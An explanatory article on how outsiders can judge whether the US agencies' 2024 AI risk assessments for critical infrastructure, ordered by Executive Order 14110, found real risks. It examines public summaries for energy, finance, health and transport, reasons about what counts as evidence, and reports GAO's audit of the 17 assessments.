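# How to judge whether government AI risk assessments written to a deadline found real risks

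## What the agencies were ordered to do, and what would count as doing it well

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave federal agencies 90 days to assess the risks that artificial intelligence poses to US critical infrastructure. This covers sixteen groups of essential services, including the power grid, banks, hospitals and transport networks. The agencies delivered an assessment for every group but have published none in full. To judge whether the assessments found real dangers or only met the deadline, people outside government have to rely on public summaries, an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is Congress's audit body, and later events. Readers of other government-ordered risk assessments often face the same difficulty.

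### The sectors and their lead agencies

The legal definition of critical infrastructure dates from 2001. It covers systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a background paper for members of Congress. Private companies own and run much of this infrastructure, and federal efforts to manage its risks often depend on their willingness to take part, so an agency will often have to ask a utility or a hospital chain which AI systems it uses.

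Federal policy divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has at least one sector risk management agency, a federal department responsible for helping to protect it. Nine agencies have this role. The table follows the list in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure* (2024), which reaffirmed the existing sectors.

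| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Energy |
| Department of the Treasury | Financial services |
| Department of Health and Human Services | Healthcare and public health |
| Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and Department of Transportation | Transportation systems |
| DHS alone | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
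| DHS and General Services Administration | Government services and facilities |
| Department of Agriculture and Department of Health and Human Services | Food and agriculture |
| Department of Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

DHS leads eight sectors alone, half of the total, and shares two more. Every agency had to send its assessment to DHS, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, wrote the template. For the eight sectors it leads alone, DHS therefore designed the form, filled it in and received the result. This did not necessarily make the work worse, but those assessments had no recipient outside DHS.

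### The order and its timetable

Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) on 30 October. Section 4.3 required the heads of the sector risk management agencies, and of other agencies with regulatory authority over critical infrastructure, to assess the potential risks of using AI in their sectors. They had to give their assessments to the Secretary of Homeland Security within 90 days, and at least once a year after that. The assessments had to include ways AI might make infrastructure more vulnerable to critical failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks, and the agencies had to consider ways to mitigate those vulnerabilities. They also had to coordinate with the director of CISA on risks that cross sectors. The order only encouraged independent regulators, including the Federal Reserve and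 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, to contribute.

The paragraph does not require agencies to estimate how likely a failure is, rank the risks, or publish anything. The next paragraph of the order requires the Treasury to issue a public report on AI and cybersecurity in finance within 150 days, so the drafters probably meant the sector assessments to stay inside government.

The order defines AI broadly, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition covers both a machine-learning model that a utility has used for years to forecast electricity demand and a chatbot that a hospital installed last month.

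*Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) gives the due date as 28 January 2024, a Sunday 90 days after 30 October 2023. GAO's audit of the assessments, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives it as Monday 29 January. The agencies also had other work under the order in those weeks. Harris and Jaikaran count more than 100 specific actions for over 50 federal entities, with 27 requirements in the part on safety and security.

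On 6 November, a week into the 90 days, CISA held a workshop on cross-sector risks with officials from the lead agencies. It also supplied a template in November or December (GAO gives both dates), and in December it issued a separate guide to risk categories and mitigation strategies. An agency that waited for the guide before starting its analysis had between 29 and 59 days left, including the year-end holidays. The template had sections for the assessment's method, the sector's uses of AI and their risks, and mitigation strategies. Neither the template nor the guide covered the likelihood of a risk, its overall level, or which safeguard would reduce which risk. GAO later counted this omission among the causes of the gaps it found.

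CISA sorted the risks into three categories. Attacks using AI are physical or cyber attacks planned, automated or scaled up with AI, for example by using AI to trick employees into revealing sensitive information. Attacks targeting AI systems are attempts to manipulate the AI that infrastructure relies on into acting harmfully. Failures in AI design and implementation are deficiencies in how people plan, build or run an AI system that cause it to malfunction or behave in unintended ways without an attacker.

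The categories differ in how much an agency has to know about its sector before it can write anything under them. A water company that uses no AI can still fall victim to a fraudulent email that a criminal wrote with AI, so an agency can fill the first category with general material on cyber threats that reads much the same for dams as for banks. For the other two, an agency needs to know which AI systems the sector runs and what they control, so they are the better place to look for sector knowledge. CISA kept the three categories in the public guidelines it released for owners and operators in April 2024, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks* reported.

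On 12 January 2024, a little over two weeks before the deadline, *CISA confers with critical infrastructure groups on AI risk assessments* (Mitchell, 2024) quoted a statement thanking industry partners for their time and feedback, "particularly in light of the quick timelines". The statement concerned the sectors that CISA itself leads, so the agency coordinating the exercise also had a tight deadline. On 29 January, the White House declared the work complete in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). Nine agencies had submitted risk assessments covering every sector, and these would be the basis for continued federal action. GAO counted 17 documents, one for each sector and a separate one for elections infrastructure, which is part of the government services and facilities sector.

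The order also required DHS to incorporate an existing federal framework for managing AI risk into safety guidelines for owners and operators within 180 days of signature. Within 240 days of those guidelines, the White House had to coordinate steps towards making all or parts of them mandatory. Agencies were meant to repeat the assessments every year. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In July 2026, GAO reported that DHS had paused work on sector assessments until a review of infrastructure policy was complete.

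### What a failure mode is

A failure mode is a specific way in which a specific system stops doing its job or does harm, with a cause and an effect. Suppose a grid operator forecasts the next day's electricity demand with a machine-learning model trained on data from ten past winters. Households then replace their gas boilers with electric heat pumps, and demand on cold mornings climbs above anything in those data. The model forecasts too little demand, so the operator schedules too few power stations and has to cut off some customers on the coldest morning of the year. Here the system is the forecasting model, the cause is a change in how demand responds to temperature, and the effect is a shortage of power.

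Engineers call this gradual loss of accuracy model drift. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, by CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, lists drifting process models and bypassed safety processes among the significant risks of putting AI into the hardware and software that control physical equipment.

By contrast, the sentence "AI systems may produce inaccurate outputs that disrupt operations" is as true of a hospital or a stock exchange as it is of the grid. It gives an engineer nothing to test, and because nobody could ever show it to be wrong about a particular system, it gives nobody a reason to change that system. From the failure mode in the example, an engineer knows which model to check, on what data and before which season. The engineer can also find out that the risk is absent, because the operator retrains the model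 every month or keeps enough spare capacity to cover the error.

An attacker can also cause a failure mode. If someone feeds false meter readings to the forecasting model, the power stations stay off in the same way, but the remedy is different because retraining the model on the corrupted readings would make things worse.

### Four questions about substance

The order sets a low standard. An agency could comply with the text of section 4.3 by listing some potential risks and considering some ways to mitigate them. An assessment is good to the extent that it names specific risks, ranks them, leaves out little that was knowable at the time, and affects decisions.

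The stated risks are specific if a reader could turn each one into a failure mode, with a system, a cause and an effect, without inventing the missing parts.

A good assessment ranks its risks. A department has limited money and staff, and an unranked list of forty risks is little help in deciding how to use them. Ranking requires judging how likely each failure is in a stated period and how much harm it would do. These judgements can be rough, but they should be specific enough for a reader to dispute, such as "more likely than not within five years" rather than "possible".

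Whether an assessment missed much should be judged against what a competent analyst could have known in January 2024. An assessment fails, at least in part, if it left out a weakness that engineers in the sector had already written about, but not if it left out a kind of AI system that appeared in 2026. This is the hardest of the four questions to answer from outside, because a reader needs an independent list of the risks to notice that one is missing.

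An assessment should have led someone to do something different, such as write a new rule, run a test, add a budget line or decide not to install a system. It doesn't count if an agency cites the assessment to support a measure it was already going to take.

An assessment can do well on one of these and badly on the rest. The Congressional Research Service describes an earlier federal exercise that did badly on more than one. In 2003 the administration of George W. Bush directed DHS to build a comprehensive database of nationally critical facilities, and in 2006 DHS claimed to have done so. That same year the department's inspector general, an internal but independent auditor, reported that the database had grown from 160 assets to 77,069, including petting zoos and water parks, and that there was no assurance the truly critical assets were in it. San Francisco entered its whole light rail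 system as one asset, while New York entered its subway stations one by one. Every entry was specific in that it named a real place, and DHS had met the requirement on paper.

Congress responded in 2007 by requiring a prioritised list. By May 2021 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level, so it was much shorter than the first list and at least coarsely ranked. But in 2022 GAO reported that CISA and other stakeholders it had interviewed found the results of little use, so the list's intended users had little reason to act on it despite the better ranking.

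### Evidence that tells two explanations apart

A reader could answer the first two questions directly from the text of an assessment. A reader who doesn't have the text must infer the quality of the work from signs such as a press release, a summary, an auditor's count or a later accident, many of which turn out to be useless.

An observation tells two explanations apart only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The rule has a simple form in probability theory. Let the two explanations be that an agency did careful work and that it did perfunctory work, meaning that it did just enough to have something to submit. Then:

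odds of careful work after the observation = odds before × (probability of the observation if the work was careful ÷ probability of the observation if it was perfunctory)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the odds stay where they were, however impressive the observation sounds.

Delivery on time is an observation of this kind, because a careful agency under a presidential deadline submits whatever it has on the due date, just as a perfunctory one submits its thin document. In April 2024, the White House credited agencies with completing every 90-, 120- and 150-day action on time in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions 180 Days Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024). By October, it said in *Key AI Accomplishments in the Year Since the Biden-Harris Administration's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) that they had completed every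 action due in the first year on time, more than one hundred in all. Those actions ranged from setting up a task force to drafting regulations, and the agencies are unlikely to have done them all equally well. If they still finished all of them on schedule, punctuality can't be used to tell which ones they did well.

Meeting the deadline is at most slight evidence that an agency was careless, even if careful agencies are more likely to overrun. If careful agencies meet such a deadline 90% of the time and perfunctory ones 99% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.91. A reader who started at even odds would then end at a 48% chance that the work was careful.

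Now suppose instead that most of the risks in an assessment name a particular system, a cause and an effect, and that this is true of 60% of careful assessments and 10% of perfunctory ones. These percentages are invented for illustration. The ratio is 6, which moves a reader from even odds to an 86% chance that the work was careful. If most of the risks do not have this form, the ratio is 0.4 to 0.9, and the chance falls to about 31%. Before giving weight to any fact about an assessment, it helps to ask how often the same fact would appear if the work had been poor.

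Several other facts about the sector assessments are weak evidence by this test. Any agency that used CISA's template would sort its risks under the same three headings, so finding those headings in seventeen documents shows only that the agencies used the template. The White House said the assessments put the country "ahead of the curve", but a press office would say that about strong and weak documents alike. CISA's remark about quick timelines confirms that time was short, which the order already shows, but not what the agencies did with that time.

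An assessment with no estimates of likelihood has less substance because it is less useful for setting priorities, however hard its authors worked. But the omission is weak evidence of carelessness, since a diligent official might well have left likelihood out if the template had no place for it. Readers should judge the document's quality separately from its authors' diligence, and for most purposes only the quality matters.

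The short deadline does not prove that the assessments were poor. By October 2023, a January 2021 statute had already made the agencies responsible for assessing risks to their sectors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had published a general guide to risk assessment in 2012 and a framework for AI risks in January 2023. A small team with good industry contacts could plausibly describe twenty real failure modes in a few weeks. Estimating how likely each one was would have been harder. CISA officials told GAO that the sectors had little historical data on AI to work from.

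## What has been published for energy, finance, health and transport

Energy is the only one of these four sectors with a public summary of its assessment. The Treasury published a long report on AI risks in finance two months after the assessments were due, but did so to satisfy a different paragraph of the order. The health and transport departments have issued papers on AI that deal partly with risk, but neither appears to have released a summary of what it sent to DHS. DHS drew on all the assessments to write public guidelines for the companies that run infrastructure.

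### Energy

On 29 April 2024 the U.S. Department of Energy released *Potential Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure*. The report summarises an interim assessment, according to the accompanying press release, *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024). The department's office for cybersecurity, energy security and emergency response (CESER) developed the assessment with energy-sector partners and support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a federal research centre.

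The press release is imprecise about what the department was publishing. Its headline announces an initial risk assessment, and CESER's director, Puesh Kumar, refers to "the assessment we are releasing today", so a hurried reader could easily think the full document is public.

CESER sorted the sector's uses of AI into ten broad sets. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Outlines 10 Categories of AI Applications for Critical Energy Infrastructure* names most of them: operational awareness, complex modelling and simulation, active controls, predictive maintenance, detecting and diagnosing anomalous events, doing the same for malicious events, forecasting, and system planning. An error would cause harm much sooner in some of these uses than in others. People planning a new power line would have years to notice bad advice from AI, but a system that controls equipment directly could do damage before anyone looks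 at it.

The department named four categories of risk. Utility Dive, a trade publication for the power industry, quotes examples from the report for three of them:

- **Unintentional failures.** A model can skew outcomes if its training data don't match the conditions it meets in use. AI that makes predictions about unexpected events, such as extreme weather, can behave in unpredictable or inaccurate ways.
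- **Attacks against AI.** In a poisoning attack, someone changes the data used to train a model so that it learns the wrong behaviour. An attacker could, for instance, alter the training data of a model that looks for physical wear in oil and gas equipment, so that it never reports that anything needs maintenance.
- **Hostile uses of AI.** AI could let less skilled attackers carry out cyber or physical attacks, or help attackers to use drones against energy sites from a distance.
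- **Compromise of the AI software supply chain.** Here the weakness enters through software that the operator gets from someone else.

The wear detector example gives a system, a cause and an effect, and an engineer could act on it. The remark about extreme weather is much vaguer, since almost any forecasting model can be inaccurate in conditions it has rarely seen. Both come from the same short public document, so no single label such as "specific" or "generic" describes all of it.

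Three of the four categories match those in CISA's template, and the energy department added the fourth, supply-chain compromise. DHS's own guidelines put supply-chain vulnerabilities under failures of design and implementation, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, so the energy department seems to have thought this danger deserved separate treatment. That is a modest sign of independent work, because an agency that was only filling in the template would have had no reason to add a category.

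CESER concluded that most of the risks "can be mitigated through best practices", by protecting important data and models, and in some cases by funding more research. This conclusion alone is too general to help a utility choose between safeguards.

The department called the assessment interim and said the sector would need regularly updated guidance. It planned listening sessions with industry and technical experts for the summer of 2024 and an updated assessment by the end of that year. It also promised to examine whether publicly available data about the energy system could help attackers, particularly those using AI tools to analyse it.

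The summary came out 91 days after the White House declared the assessments complete, which is slightly longer than agencies had to write them. CESER and the laboratory could have improved the analysis in that time, so a good example in the summary is evidence that the department understood the risk by April, and somewhat weaker evidence that the example was in the January document.

On the same day, the department published a second report, *AI for Energy*, on what AI could do for grid planning, permitting, operations and resilience. A separate paragraph of the order required this public report on AI's potential to improve the electric grid, according to the National Law Review's *300 Days Since Biden's AI Executive Order* (2024). Anyone judging the sector assessment should use the CESER report and not count the benefits discussed in *AI for Energy* for or against it.

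### Finance

The public document on finance is the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024). The Treasury states in the introduction that the report fulfils the order's separate 150-day requirement, so it is not the finance counterpart of the energy summary. The Treasury wrote this report to advise banks and the sector assessment to inform the government, and it could have done one well and the other badly.

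The Treasury based the report on 42 in-depth interviews in late 2023 with financial institutions of all sizes, trade associations, payment companies, consultants, regulatory advocacy groups and technology firms, including some that sell security products with AI features. The Financial Services Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body of about 50 trade associations, market operators and large firms, held its own discussions that autumn and invited the Treasury to take part. The Treasury attached the council's February 2024 paper as an annex.

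These conversations happened around the same time as the work on the sector assessment, which began at the end of October. The Treasury could well have used the same material for the report and the assessment. If it did, the report gives some idea of what its officials knew by the deadline, but not what they chose to send to DHS.

Treasury officials wrote that these observations reflect the participants' perceptions and are not "an authoritative assessment of actual AI usage". The participants did not agree on what "artificial intelligence" meant, and some complained that vendors' descriptions of their products didn't match how the banks understood them to work. Although interviews are a quick way to learn what worries an industry, they don't give a reliable count of its AI systems. Firms that sell protection against a threat also have a reason to emphasise it.

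The report lists four ways in which attackers can use AI:

- They can write more convincing fraudulent messages and tailor them to wealthy customers.
- They can produce new malware, or alter existing malware enough that automated detection misses it.
- They can find weaknesses in a bank's systems faster than the bank repairs them.
- They can spread disinformation alongside an attack to make it more effective.

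It then lists four kinds of attack on the AI systems themselves. Data poisoning works in finance much as it does in energy. A criminal who got stolen-card purchases labelled as genuine in the training data could teach a fraud detector to let such purchases through. In an evasion attack, the criminal crafts an input that gets the desired answer from an already trained model. Data leakage means extracting confidential information by querying a model repeatedly. In model extraction, the attacker steals the model by sending enough queries to build a working copy.

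Interviewees agreed most about impersonation. The report describes one of the earliest documented cases, in which fraudsters reportedly used an AI-generated voice to pose as a chief executive and got a British subsidiary to transfer nearly $250,000. In 2024, fraudsters reportedly posed as a chief financial officer and obtained $25 million from an employee in Hong Kong. Most representatives of financial institutions said that successful attacks so far had mainly involved deceiving people and faking identities. The report doesn't rank its lists, but these accounts give a rough idea of which threats had already caused losses.

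Some of the other figures are less useful for judging AI risk because they don't separate AI's contribution from the rest of the fraud. The report cites an estimate that synthetic identity fraud, in which criminals invent a person using details from several real people, cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, and a survey in which 87% of the companies questioned had given credit to such customers. The 2016 figure predates modern generative AI, and the Treasury acknowledges that the survey's researchers could not explicitly link the recent growth in this fraud to AI.

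The Treasury also identified a more distinctive risk to small banks. One large firm told it that training models on the firm's own historical data had cut fraud by an estimated 50%. Small banks have fewer past cases to learn from, and financial firms share little fraud data, apart from some efforts in banking. The Treasury expected criminals blocked by large firms to move on to institutions with weaker models. Several people it interviewed thought this might in time push the sector towards fewer, larger firms. A sector-wide assessment ought to find this sort of risk, because it depends on how the whole sector is organised and a bank looking only at its own systems could easily miss it.

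The Treasury also found that banks often depend on AI they can't inspect. Many of the banks it interviewed bought at least some of their security or anti-fraud AI from vendors, which sometimes relied on other vendors. This can make it hard for a bank to find out what data a system was trained on or where its customers' data go.

Participants disagreed about how new the risks were. Some experts thought advanced AI would give attackers an advantage at first, while many believed that most of the risks did not go beyond ordinary software vulnerabilities and that banks could manage them like other IT risks. The report presents both views without settling the question, and advises firms to extend their existing controls.

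The Treasury report's exclusions limit its use as a substitute for the sector assessment. The Treasury left out consumer and investor protection, discriminatory effects, financial stability and questions of regulation. In a footnote, it also excluded bias, unethical uses and false outputs as not necessarily relevant to cybersecurity and fraud. Many of these belong to CISA's category of failures in design and implementation. For example, a lending model that misjudges borrowers after interest rates rise, with no attacker involved, would be outside the report's scope. The Treasury does discuss how hard it is to explain a model's outputs, and it found no suitable framework for testing models whose workings are hidden. But a reader can't tell from the report how the sector assessment dealt with AI failures that don't involve an attacker.

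In December 2024 the Treasury published a broader report on the uses, opportunities and risks of AI in financial services, drawing on public comments requested that June. Like the March report, it is separate from the sector assessment, which was due almost a year earlier. American Banker's *Treasury issues new AI risk tools for banks* describes the Treasury's more recent tools, which include a matrix of 230 control objectives developed by a public-private group. A control objective states what a safeguard should achieve, so a list of them is not an assessment of which failures are likely.

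### Health

The White House listed the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) among the agencies that had submitted an assessment, but HHS does not appear to have published a summary.

The nearest substitute is a strategic plan for AI that HHS released on 10 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* links the plan to section 8(b) of the order, in the part on protecting consumers, patients, passengers and students. According to TechTarget, the plan is nearly 200 pages long and covers seven areas. One is cybersecurity and critical infrastructure protection, and others include medical research, healthcare delivery and public health. For each area, HHS set out trends, possible uses, risks and an action plan.

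The HHS plan's format resembles a sector assessment, and its part on infrastructure protection is the obvious place to look for the department's views on attacks against hospitals. But HHS had almost a year longer to write the plan than the assessment, so the department may have identified a risk that the plan describes well in January 2024 or learned about it in the following months. A serious gap in the plan would be more informative. It would suggest that the assessment missed the danger too, since a department is unlikely to describe a danger in detail in one document and then forget it in the next. Officials could still have left it out of the plan for security reasons.

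HHS published several other documents on AI while the order was in force. The National Law Review lists principles on racial bias in healthcare algorithms, a plan for the use of automated systems in public benefits, and a strategy for the safety and effectiveness of AI in healthcare. They deal with harm to patients or applicants, whereas the infrastructure assessment was supposed to cover what could stop a hospital from working. A biased algorithm can treat thousands of people unfairly while the hospital runs normally. These risks can overlap, for example if a faulty triage system sends too many patients to one emergency department.

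A later HHS strategy, from December 2025, has even less to do with the sector risk assessments. The American Hospital Association (2025) reports that it covers internal operations, research and public health, and that HHS wrote it to support the Trump administration's AI policy. The order that required the sector assessments had been revoked almost eleven months earlier.

The Healthcare and Public Health Sector Coordinating Council, a partnership between companies and government, published a paper on nine cybersecurity concerns about AI in clinical and administrative use. According to the American Hospital Association's summary, these include evasion, data poisoning, copying of models and the exploitation of ordinary software flaws. Lead agencies had asked for input from 17 of the 18 sector councils that answered GAO's questions, so the councils are a likely source of material for the assessments.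 If HHS ever releases its assessment, the paper will be a useful independent list to compare it with. The paper can't replace the assessment, because HHS was free to ignore it.

### Transport

The Department of Transportation shares responsibility for transport with two parts of DHS, the Transportation Security Administration and the Coast Guard. The three produced one joint assessment for the sector, and none appears to have published a summary.

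On 3 May 2024, the U.S. Department of Transportation asked the public for views on applications of AI across all modes of transport, opportunities, and emerging challenges (Federal Register, 2024). It gave people 60 days to reply. The department made the request under section 8(c) of the order, which told its infrastructure research agency to explore AI in transport.

This is weak evidence that the department did not yet know the risks three months after it submitted an assessment of them. The order required the exploration whether or not the assessment was good, and a department that had already found twenty real dangers could still benefit from asking for more. The replies are more useful as evidence of what people outside government could have told the department.

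In September 2024 the U.S. Department of Transportation's centre for the safety of highly automated systems published a white paper on AI risk. According to an outside organisation's summary, TrustThink's *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (2025), the paper explains how to identify, assess and reduce risks from AI in transport, especially in highly automated systems. Its intended readers include safety engineers, regulators and transport operators. The department describes a related paper from the centre as a framework for checking the safety, performance and security of AI components throughout their life cycle.

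These papers describe a method that a railway could use to assess its own signalling software, but they were not written to report which failures threaten American railways. They focus on automated vehicles and infrastructure and cover much of the sector only lightly, including software that plans freight movements or helps to screen baggage. The risk paper came out eight months after the deadline, so the sector assessment could not have been based on the published version.

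### The DHS guidelines

DHS released *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risk*, its safety and security guidelines for owners and operators, on 26 April 2024 under the third paragraph of section 4.3. The guidelines open with what CISA learned from comparing the sector assessments, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. For health and transport, this is the closest the public can get to the contents of the January documents.

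The agencies had identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA sorted into ten categories. GAO gives the number in each.

| Category of use | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Operational awareness (understanding what is happening in an operation) | 22 |
| Performance optimisation | 22 |
| Automating routine tasks | 21 |
| Detecting events or changes | 19 |
| Forecasting | 16 |
| Developing new products and services | 14 |
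| Planning and designing new systems | 14 |
| Automated customer service | 10 |
| Modelling and simulation | 7 |
| Physical security | 5 |

The figures add up to 150, or about nine for each of the 17 assessments. The Department of Energy's public summary has ten sets of applications for energy alone, with names such as "predictive maintenance". If the other agencies grouped applications about as broadly, a "use" in this table is a type of task, not a particular system. Dozens of power companies might use hundreds of different models for predictive maintenance, with different weaknesses, and these would still appear in the table as one use for energy.

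The table also mixes uses that existed in early 2024 with ones that agencies expected later. Performance optimisation shares first place, yet the agencies reported relatively low current adoption of AI for optimisation, forecasting, modelling and simulation. A large number therefore doesn't mean that the sectors already depended on AI for that task. DHS counted benefits, so the numbers don't measure danger either. A count of the risks would have been more relevant to the order.

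CISA's comparison found that the agencies generally saw AI as potentially transformative but risky. They thought it could help with old problems such as logistics, quality control and cyber defence, and they expected adversaries to use it to improve their existing methods of cyber attack. They suggested established safeguards, such as planning for incidents, training staff and checking suppliers, and some specific to AI, such as validating data and models and having people monitor automated processes.

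Almost any official could have written most of this in an afternoon, so it is weak evidence of careful work. The findings on adoption are better evidence. Agencies reported that their sectors had mostly used AI for functions that were already partly automated, that predictive AI was more common than other kinds, and that more complex uses were still to come. These claims about what companies were doing could have been false, and an agency would need some contact with its sector to make them with confidence. However, an outsider might have guessed the same from general knowledge of the technology in 2023.

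The guidelines divide each of the three categories of risk into subtypes. Hogan Lovells lists manipulation of algorithms or data, evasion, interruption of service, model inversion (working backwards from a model's answers to the data behind it) and model extraction among the attacks on AI systems. Failures of design and implementation include inconsistent maintenance, relying on AI too much or too little, statistical bias, and brittleness, a tendency to fail when conditions change slightly.

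These subtypes are more precise than the category headings, but the failures they describe could still affect any of the sixteen sectors. DHS told owners and operators that risks depend on context and that companies should consider how their own sector uses AI. It organised its advice around the four functions of the federal AI risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage. A water company that follows this advice has to identify its failure modes itself.

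### What outsiders could verify

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) and two other Stanford groups built a public tracker to follow the order's implementation, with a row for each requirement. Separate columns show what the White House reported, what the responsible agency reported, and what the researchers could verify. The researchers marked a requirement as implemented in the last column only if they found enough public evidence apart from the White House's fact sheets.

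The separation was useful in the row for the sector assessments. In early February 2024, days after the White House had reported the assessments complete, the researchers found no conclusive details beyond its statement. They noted that the sensitivity of the subject probably prevented more public reporting. When the energy summary appeared in April, they accepted that the Department of Energy had met its part of the requirement. By 31 May they had still found no conclusive evidence for the other agencies, so they left the row as "in progress".

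The researchers had no such difficulty with the Treasury report and the DHS guidelines, which were public, and both are marked as implemented. The tracker was therefore good at separating announcements from published work, but it could not distinguish an agency that kept an excellent assessment confidential from one that had submitted nothing. The researchers also did not grade quality. They accepted the energy summary because it existed and matched the requirement.

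The tracker's last status update was in June 2024. In December GAO reported that it had analysed all 17 assessments, which shows that the agencies had submitted them. The tracker is therefore out of date as evidence that the other eight agencies might not have submitted theirs.

### What can be inferred from a summary

A vague summary can come from a vague assessment, or from a specific one if the agency removed details that might help an attacker. Officials have reason not to publish, for example, a list of the power grid control systems that are easiest to deceive. For the same reason, GAO did not identify the agencies or sectors behind its specific findings.

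The likelihood ratio helps to show how much a reader should conclude. Suppose that half of all specific assessments lose their detail on the way to publication, and that 95% of vague assessments lead to vague summaries. The remaining 5% gain a few good examples because someone improves the text afterwards. These numbers are invented. For a reader who starts at even odds:

- A vague summary has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.53. The chance that the full assessment was specific falls to about 34%.
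- A specific summary has a ratio of 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10. The chance rises to about 91%.

Specific content in a summary is thus much stronger evidence than its absence. The result depends on how much work the agency did between the assessment and the summary. If it had three months to improve the text, as the Department of Energy did, perhaps 20% of vague assessments would lead to specific summaries. The ratio for a specific summary would then drop to 2.5, and the chance to about 71%.

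The DHS guidelines went through even more editing. CISA reduced 17 documents to their common findings, and DHS then wrote advice meant to suit dams as well as banks. The guidelines would be general even if every assessment had been detailed and nobody had removed anything for security, so their generality is almost worthless as evidence about the health or transport assessment.

Secrecy is a good reason for an agency to leave out company names, site locations and untreated weaknesses, but a much weaker reason to leave out how it gathered its information or decided that one risk was more serious than another. It is also a poor reason to omit failures that the government has discussed elsewhere. For example, CISA and its Australian counterpart have published warnings about model drift, so a summary could mention drift in demand forecasting without telling an attacker anything new. The energy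 department's example of a wear detector is a good model because it describes a complete chain of events without identifying a pipeline.

At least some of the vagueness was in the original documents. GAO, which read them in full, describes one assessment that referred to multiple strategies for keeping networks reliable but did not state what they were. GAO doesn't name the sector, so readers can't tie the example to a particular agency, but it shows that detail missing from a published summary may not exist in the confidential version either.

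Whether a department published its assessment is only weak evidence of the assessment's quality. A cautious department might withhold even a very good assessment, and a department embarrassed by its work would also withhold it. The energy department's release of a summary therefore counts slightly in its favour, and the fact that HHS and the transport agencies published nothing counts only slightly against them.

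Anyone can request the full documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold some material, including classified and confidential business information. The redacted passages are likely to be the ones that name systems and weaknesses, so a heavily redacted document could be more specific than one released almost whole.

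## What the auditors checked

GAO is the only auditor known to have read all 17 sector risk assessments. It checked whether each one contained six parts that federal guidance calls for, including a description of the method and a list of safeguards. Nearly all the assessments included the parts that had a section in CISA's template, and hardly any included the parts that the template left out. GAO did not test whether the stated risks were real. Inspectors general have reviewed AI in several departments since the assessments were due, but they mostly looked at how those departments manage their own systems.

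### How GAO chose its criteria

The order didn't define a good risk assessment, so the auditors drew on guidance from the White House, DHS and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), along with GAO's own 2021 framework for holding agencies to account for their use of AI. They selected six activities that they considered the foundation of any such assessment, then checked the list with experts inside and outside GAO, including some at DHS.

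DHS therefore had a say in a standard that its own template failed to meet. This is a reason to trust the criteria, since a department gains nothing by approving a list that makes its guidance look incomplete. One of the source documents, the national security memorandum of April 2024, came out three months after the assessments were due, so it would be unfair to mark an agency down for not following it. But the memorandum probably made little difference, because the agencies' most common omission was likelihood, which is basic to NIST's 2012 guide.

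GAO expects an assessment to give four factors for each risk. A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, and a vulnerability is a weakness that the threat could exploit. Likelihood is the probability that the threat can exploit the vulnerability, and impact is the size of the resulting harm.

These definitions come from information security, and they suit attacks better than accidents. If someone feeds false meter readings to a model that forecasts electricity demand, the attacker is the threat and the unprotected meter is the vulnerability. The threat and the vulnerability are harder to identify when households switch to heat pumps and the model's forecasts gradually become less accurate. The definition of impact fits even less well. It covers harm from the unauthorised disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, and from the loss of information or of access to a system.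 In the heat pump case, customers lose power even though nobody has tampered with anything and the model is still running. The auditors may have applied the definition broadly, but read literally it leaves out much of CISA's third category, failures in design and implementation.

An assessment got full credit for an activity if it addressed every element of that activity, partial credit if it addressed at least one but not all, and no credit if it addressed none.

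The auditors also interviewed officials and sent a questionnaire to the sector coordinating councils. Nearly all the councils that replied said the agencies had asked for their input. GAO doesn't report whether the agencies used that input, or whether the councils thought the finished assessments described their industries accurately. People who run power stations and hospitals were the best available judges of whether a stated risk was real, so their opinion of the assessments would have been more useful than confirmation that the agencies had consulted them.

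### The results

The table gives the number of assessments that received each level of credit.

| Activity | What GAO looked for | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting the method | Purpose, scope, sources, analytical approach, and any constraints or assumptions | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Identifying uses of AI | Actual or potential uses in the sector | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Identifying risks | Threats, vulnerabilities, likelihood and impact | 0 | 16 | 1 |
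| Evaluating the level of risk | A measure that combines likelihood and impact | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Identifying mitigation strategies | Safeguards against the risks | 16 | 0 | 1 |
| Mapping mitigation strategies to risks | Which risks each safeguard is meant to address | 0 | 7 | 10 |

According to GAO's figures, none of the assessments received even partial credit for evaluating the level of risk, although its summary says only that none "fully evaluated" it. Most of the assessments did state how much harm a risk could do, but the auditors gave no credit for this under level of risk because impact is only half of the measure.

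Only one assessment stated likelihood. It got no more than partial credit for identifying risks, so it must have left out at least one of threats, vulnerabilities and impact. None of the 17 documents therefore included all four factors.

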